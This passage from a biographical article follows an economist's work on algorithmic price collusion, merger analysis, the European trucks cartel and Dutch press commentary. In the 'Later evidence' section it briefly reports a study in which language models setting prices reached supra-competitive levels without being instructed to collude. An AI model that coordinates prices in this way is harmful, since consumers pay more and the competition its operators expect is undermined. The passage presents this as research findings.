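The 2022 paper rejects the word "autonomous" on the grounds that algorithms do what their programmers have them do, and that a programmer who had studied the equations could have known in advance that collusive equilibria were possible. Klein uses the word more narrowly, to mean that nobody instructs the algorithms to collude and that they do not communicate, which is true in both models.

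The final version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that using the same algorithm, settings and starting time "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement". If firms needed such an agreement, existing law would already cover it, and Klein would have less reason to call for a new legal basis. But competitors can also get the same software by buying it from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov point out that nobody outside the companies can see how often this happens among petrol stations, and recommend that authorities conduct a census.

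Den Boer and his co-authors believe that someone could build an effective colluding algorithm, and cite designs of their own. They argue that, to be a practical threat, such an algorithm would have to cope with random demand that the firms do not know beforehand, and raise profits soon enough to matter to the firms. It should also work without a common start and do well against competitors that use other reasonable algorithms. Klein's simulations meet at most the first of these conditions, in that his algorithms do not know the demand curve.

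Klein and his critics have fairly similar views on what authorities should do for now. The critics see no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where companies use them to carry out a cartel agreement or program them to collude. Klein had also called the immediate concern overblown, but he wanted authorities to investigate markets and lawmakers to prepare. His critics first want to see an algorithm that could collude in practice.

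### Later evidence

Later studies have looked at more realistic conditions. Gonzalo Ballestero added randomly changing costs to Klein's model and found, in an article published in 2026, that the algorithms still earned supra-competitive profits, although uncertainty made collusion harder. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues had language models set the prices, and the models quickly reached supra-competitive levels without instructions to collude. The objection about learning time applies less to these models because they are already trained. The best evidence from a real market is still the study of German petrol stations. In the published version, Assad and colleagues find that software raised margins only at stations with local competitors, and in markets with two or three stations only if all of them adopted it. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote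 the study, put the average increase at about 15%, and the increase where all stations adopted at almost 40%. Stations in those markets became more likely to respond at once to a competitor's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This looks like a punishment strategy, but the study cannot show that the algorithms learned it by themselves, because the researchers had no access to the software.

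## Consulting, teaching and later publications

Klein became a consultant at Oxera in April 2020, half a year before he defended his thesis, and a senior consultant in December 2021. The firm advises companies, regulators, policymakers and lawyers on competition, finance and regulation. In August 2020 he began teaching one day a week at Utrecht University, as a lecturer until July 2023 and as an assistant professor since then. He teaches master's students in law and economics about cartels, mergers, market definition, abuse of dominance and the restrictions suppliers place on distributors.

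In May 2026, his company profile still listed him as a senior consultant and assistant professor. By August, Oxera described him as a managing consultant.

### Merger cases

Companies that want to merge often hire economists to predict how the deal will affect prices, and competition authorities make their own predictions. Klein has worked on several mergers that went to an in-depth investigation. Oxera's profile of him lists the deals but not most of the clients.

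In 2023 the Dutch telecoms company KPN wanted to buy Youfone, a fast-growing provider of cheap mobile plans that ran on KPN's network. The Dutch competition authority (ACM) feared that the market for no-frills plans would lose an important competitor, as it explained in *Further investigation needed into acquisition of Youfone by KPN* (2023). It cleared the deal in March 2024. Consumers could still choose among many other cheap providers, and an economic study estimated that the effect on prices would be between a 0.4% fall and a 0.7% rise.

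The ACM also considered whether KPN would keep offering good terms to other providers that use its network. These providers had not switched networks in ten years, because switching is difficult, but they had won better terms by threatening to switch. The threat works only if other network owners are willing to host them, so the ACM promised to keep watching the market.

The ACM was stricter about another case on Klein's list, FincoEnergies' takeover of its competitor, the fuel supplier Oliehandel Klaas de Boer. The two companies were practically the only suppliers of marine fuel in Harlingen, Lauwersoog, Eemshaven-Delfzijl and Den Helder. The ACM expected prices to rise because many of their customers, such as fishermen and ferry operators, could not easily refuel elsewhere due to distance and cost. It cleared the deal in April 2025 on condition that the companies sell five tankers, a storage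 terminal, the customers tied to these ports and the Klaas de Boer name to another supplier.

To reach such a conclusion, an authority has to define the market, which means deciding which products and places compete with one another. Klein and three co-authors discussed two criteria for this in the Journal of Antitrust Enforcement in 2025. The first is substitutability, or whether customers would switch between products or places. The second is whether competition works in much the same way throughout an area. The two criteria can lead to different market definitions, as in the northern ports. A fisherman in Harlingen will not sail to Den Helder for fuel, so the two ports are separate markets under the first criterion. But if the same two suppliers dominate both ports, competition may work so similarly that an authority could analyse them together.

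Klein was also on a 16-person team that analysed the Turkish manufacturer Arçelik's purchase of Whirlpool's European appliance business. According to Oxera's *Arçelik’s acquisition of Whirlpool*, the team studied whether shops could stop the merged company from raising its prices. It concluded that shops could credibly threaten to buy from other manufacturers, because none of the brands was indispensable. The European Commission approved the deal in October 2023 without an in-depth investigation. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared it in March 2024 after an in-depth investigation. In announcing its decision, the CMA cited competition from Bosch, Samsung, Hisense and others, and Whirlpool's long decline. It did not mention the bargaining power of shops, so it is unclear how much Oxera's analysis mattered.

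Klein has also written about harm from mergers between companies that hardly compete. In 2024 he and two co-authors published an article on ecosystems, the sets of related services that a company offers to the same customers. For example, a dominant hotel-booking site might buy a flight-booking site. Prices need not rise, but travellers who book a flight there may then book a hotel without looking elsewhere, which makes it harder for other hotel sites to challenge the dominant one. That year, Klein and R. Dahan also argued in the Dutch economics magazine *ESB* for greater powers over small takeovers.

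The European Commission is revising its merger guidelines and expects to finish by the end of 2026. It commissioned a study from Oxera on how mergers affect investment, innovation and the entry of new competitors. Oxera named Klein as one of four economists on its team, who worked with three academics and reviewed more than 450 publications. They recommended judging a merger by its expected effect on consumers, including buyers of future products, and proposed a "sliding scale" on which companies must show stronger benefits when the expected harm is larger or more immediate.

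### Exclusivity in sport

Oxera names the clients in one case. In 2022 and 2023, Klein supported the International Padel Federation and the Professional Padel Association in a dispute with World Padel Tour, a professional circuit for the racket sport. The dispute, before the European Commission and Spanish courts, concerned EU rules on restrictive agreements and abuse of dominance.

Klein also wrote about whether a dominant sports organiser may demand exclusivity from athletes or clubs. Exclusive contracts can protect an organiser's investment in a competition, but they can also deprive a newcomer of the players it needs. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled against sports associations that used their approval rules to exclude competing organisers arbitrarily. The cases concerned football's European Super League and the International Skating Union. R. Gastal and Klein published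 an economic appraisal of the judgments in 2024.

### The European trucks cartel

Klein's most detailed academic work since his dissertation is about a cartel case in which Oxera worked for the defendants. From 1997 to 2011, executives of the major European truck manufacturers met regularly to exchange gross list prices and occasionally agreed to raise them. They also coordinated when to introduce cleaner engines and how to pass on the cost. The European Commission fined most of the manufacturers in 2016 and Scania in 2017, and truck buyers across Europe sued for damages.

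A gross list price is only an internal starting point. Manufacturers and dealers negotiated discounts with individual customers, so it was not obvious that anyone had paid more because of the cartel. EU law presumes that cartels cause harm, but defendants can try to prove otherwise.

*Package deal*, a 2021 Oxera article that Klein lists among his publications, applies EU courts' conditions for tacit collusion to cartels as well. Competitors must be able to detect and punish cheating, and outsiders must not be able to undermine the high price. A truck manufacturer, for example, could hardly punish its competitors' private discounts because it could hardly see them.

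The manufacturers submitted an Oxera report to the Amsterdam District Court to argue that sharing information does not by itself raise prices. The court rejected their defence in May 2021. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Dutch court establishes the liability of the cartelists* (2021), the court relied on a report for the claimants by Joseph Harrington, who had sat on Klein's thesis committee, and Maarten Pieter Schinkel, who had supervised the thesis.

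Klein had been working since 2020 on a study for truck manufacturers about how such conduct might cause harm. He and Bertram Neurohr, an Oxera colleague, then wrote two articles on Harrington's theories. In the 2023 article, they disclosed that they were working for the defendants in several countries and that neither they nor Oxera had received outside payment for writing it.

### Exchanging list prices

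Harrington had proposed a way for list prices to raise final prices even if nobody monitors discounts. Two firms choose their list prices and show them to each other. Each can then charge customers less than its list price, but discounting is costly, for instance because the firm's internal pricing process is rigid. If one firm shows a low list price, the other will cut its final price in response. Both firms therefore set high list prices, and the cost of discounting keeps their final prices high. Harrington concluded that courts should presume private exchanges of list prices to be harmful.

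Klein and Neurohr accepted that this could happen in theory and examined when it would. If discounts cost nothing, list prices have no effect. As discounts become more expensive, the two firms can maintain a higher price, but each could also gain more by showing a lower list price from the start. Beyond a certain cost, that gain outweighs the loss from the competitor's response and the high price collapses. Firms can maintain the high price in fewer circumstances when there are more of them, when their products are less similar or when production costs are higher.

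In a numerical illustration, the overcharge was at most 18.5% of the price customers paid when there were two firms and at most 5.5% when there were six. The Amsterdam case involved six groups of truck manufacturers, but the illustration does not use data from the truck market, so its percentages are not estimates of what truck buyers lost.

The result disappears if firms compete by choosing how much to produce. When a manufacturer learns that a competitor plans to build more trucks, its best response is to build fewer, because extra trucks would push the price down further. Each firm can then expand without being punished, so neither has a reason to hold back.

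Klein and Neurohr also asked how a firm could trust the list prices that its competitors showed it. A competitor could show a high price and use a lower one internally. Harrington suggested that firms could check list prices against the prices customers paid and retaliate if they found cheating. But the theory was attractive for the trucks case because it did not require such checks. Firms would also have an incentive to make their internal pricing more flexible, which would weaken the effect of list prices.

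Their last objection was to the presumption of harm. Harrington argued that firms could get any legitimate benefit from exchanging prices by publishing them instead. Klein and Neurohr replied that this might justify banning private exchanges, but would not prove that a particular exchange had hurt anyone. They gave the example of a customer who shows a driving licence to buy alcohol. The customer could have shown a passport instead, but using the licence does not prove that they plan to drive drunk.

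The distinction matters in a damages case because buyers are compensated only for harm. The article does not establish that truck buyers were unharmed. It leaves aside the occasional agreements to raise list prices because Klein and Neurohr considered the information exchange the only sustained part of the conduct.

### Coordinating costs

Harrington's other theory, in *Cost Coordination* (2025), does involve coordination. It concerns executives who want to collude but leave pricing to their sales staff because the staff know what each customer is willing to pay. Telling the staff about the cartel would make discovery more likely, and setting prices centrally would waste their knowledge. The executives can instead agree with their competitors to overstate the costs that the staff use in pricing.

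Suppose a truck costs €80,000 to make and a salesperson adds 10%. If head office tells the salesperson that the cost is €84,000, the quote rises from €88,000 to €92,400, and the salesperson doesn't need to know about any cartel. An earlier version of the paper, *Cost Coordination* (2023), lists trucks among the real cases that inspired the model. In that case, list prices would have served as the inflated costs.

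Klein and Neurohr (2024), in *The cost coordination theory of harm and the EU trucks case*, called the theory valuable but doubted that it fitted the facts. It assumes that the manufacturers coordinated list prices persistently, although they may have done so only occasionally. It also assumes that they could see enough of each other's final prices to detect and punish cheating. The European Commission said in a 2006 merger decision that the truck market lacked transparency, but in 2016 it called the market highly transparent. The theory further assumes that local salespeople interpret a higher list price as a higher cost, when they might attribute it to something else, such as stronger demand.

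Klein and Neurohr also argued that coordinating costs is generally harder to sustain than coordinating prices, and raises prices less. But in the published version of his paper, Harrington finds that coordinating costs can be more profitable if markets vary enough or the firms' products are different enough. Trucks come in many configurations and sell at individually negotiated prices, so the truck market may well meet those conditions.

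Two later judgments went against the manufacturers. In September 2025 the Ghent Court of Appeal accepted that the lower levels of the distribution chain did not know about the cartel and that they treated higher list prices as real changes in costs or the market. Klein and Neurohr had questioned this assumption about salespeople. The court estimated the overcharge itself, at 7.5%, because it thought an expert investigation would take too long and cost too much, according to CDC Cartel Damage Claims' *Ghent Court of Appeal awards 7.5% overcharge in Trucks Cartel case* (2026). CDC is also pursuing damages from the truck manufacturers.

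The Amsterdam District Court (2026) put the overcharge at 7% in April, based on a statistical analysis by CDC's experts. This challenges the manufacturers more strongly than the Ghent estimate does, because Klein and Neurohr argued in 2023 that whether exchanging list prices causes harm is an empirical question. The court has not yet decided how much of the overcharge the buyers passed on to their customers.

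### Commentary in the Dutch press

Klein also writes for Dutch newspapers and magazines, often about whether weak competition explains high prices. When inflation rose, critics accused companies of *graaiflatie* ("grabflation"), or raising prices by more than their costs had risen to increase profits. In a March 2023 column for the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, Klein argued that the answer was taxation, not a moral appeal to companies. In January 2024 he, Schinkel and S. van Tartwijk published the article *Graaiflatiespoken zien* ("Seeing grabflation ghosts") in *ESB*. The title plays on a Dutch idiom for imagining dangers.

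He applied similar scepticism to the savings market. In August 2024 *Het Financieele Dagblad* published a column by Klein under a headline to the effect that the large banks were not tacitly colluding and that readers should look first at "lazy savers". In 2025 he and a co-author published an article in a Dutch competition law journal examining the ACM's findings on competition for savings.

Suppose a bank holds €100 billion in savings, earns 3% on the money and pays savers 1.5%. If it raises the savings rate to 2%, its margin falls from 1.5% to 1%, and it has to attract another €50 billion to earn the same profit. If few people ever move their savings, the bank will keep its rate low whatever its competitors do.

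Low savings rates are therefore weak evidence of tacit collusion, just as high prices alone were in Klein's simulations.
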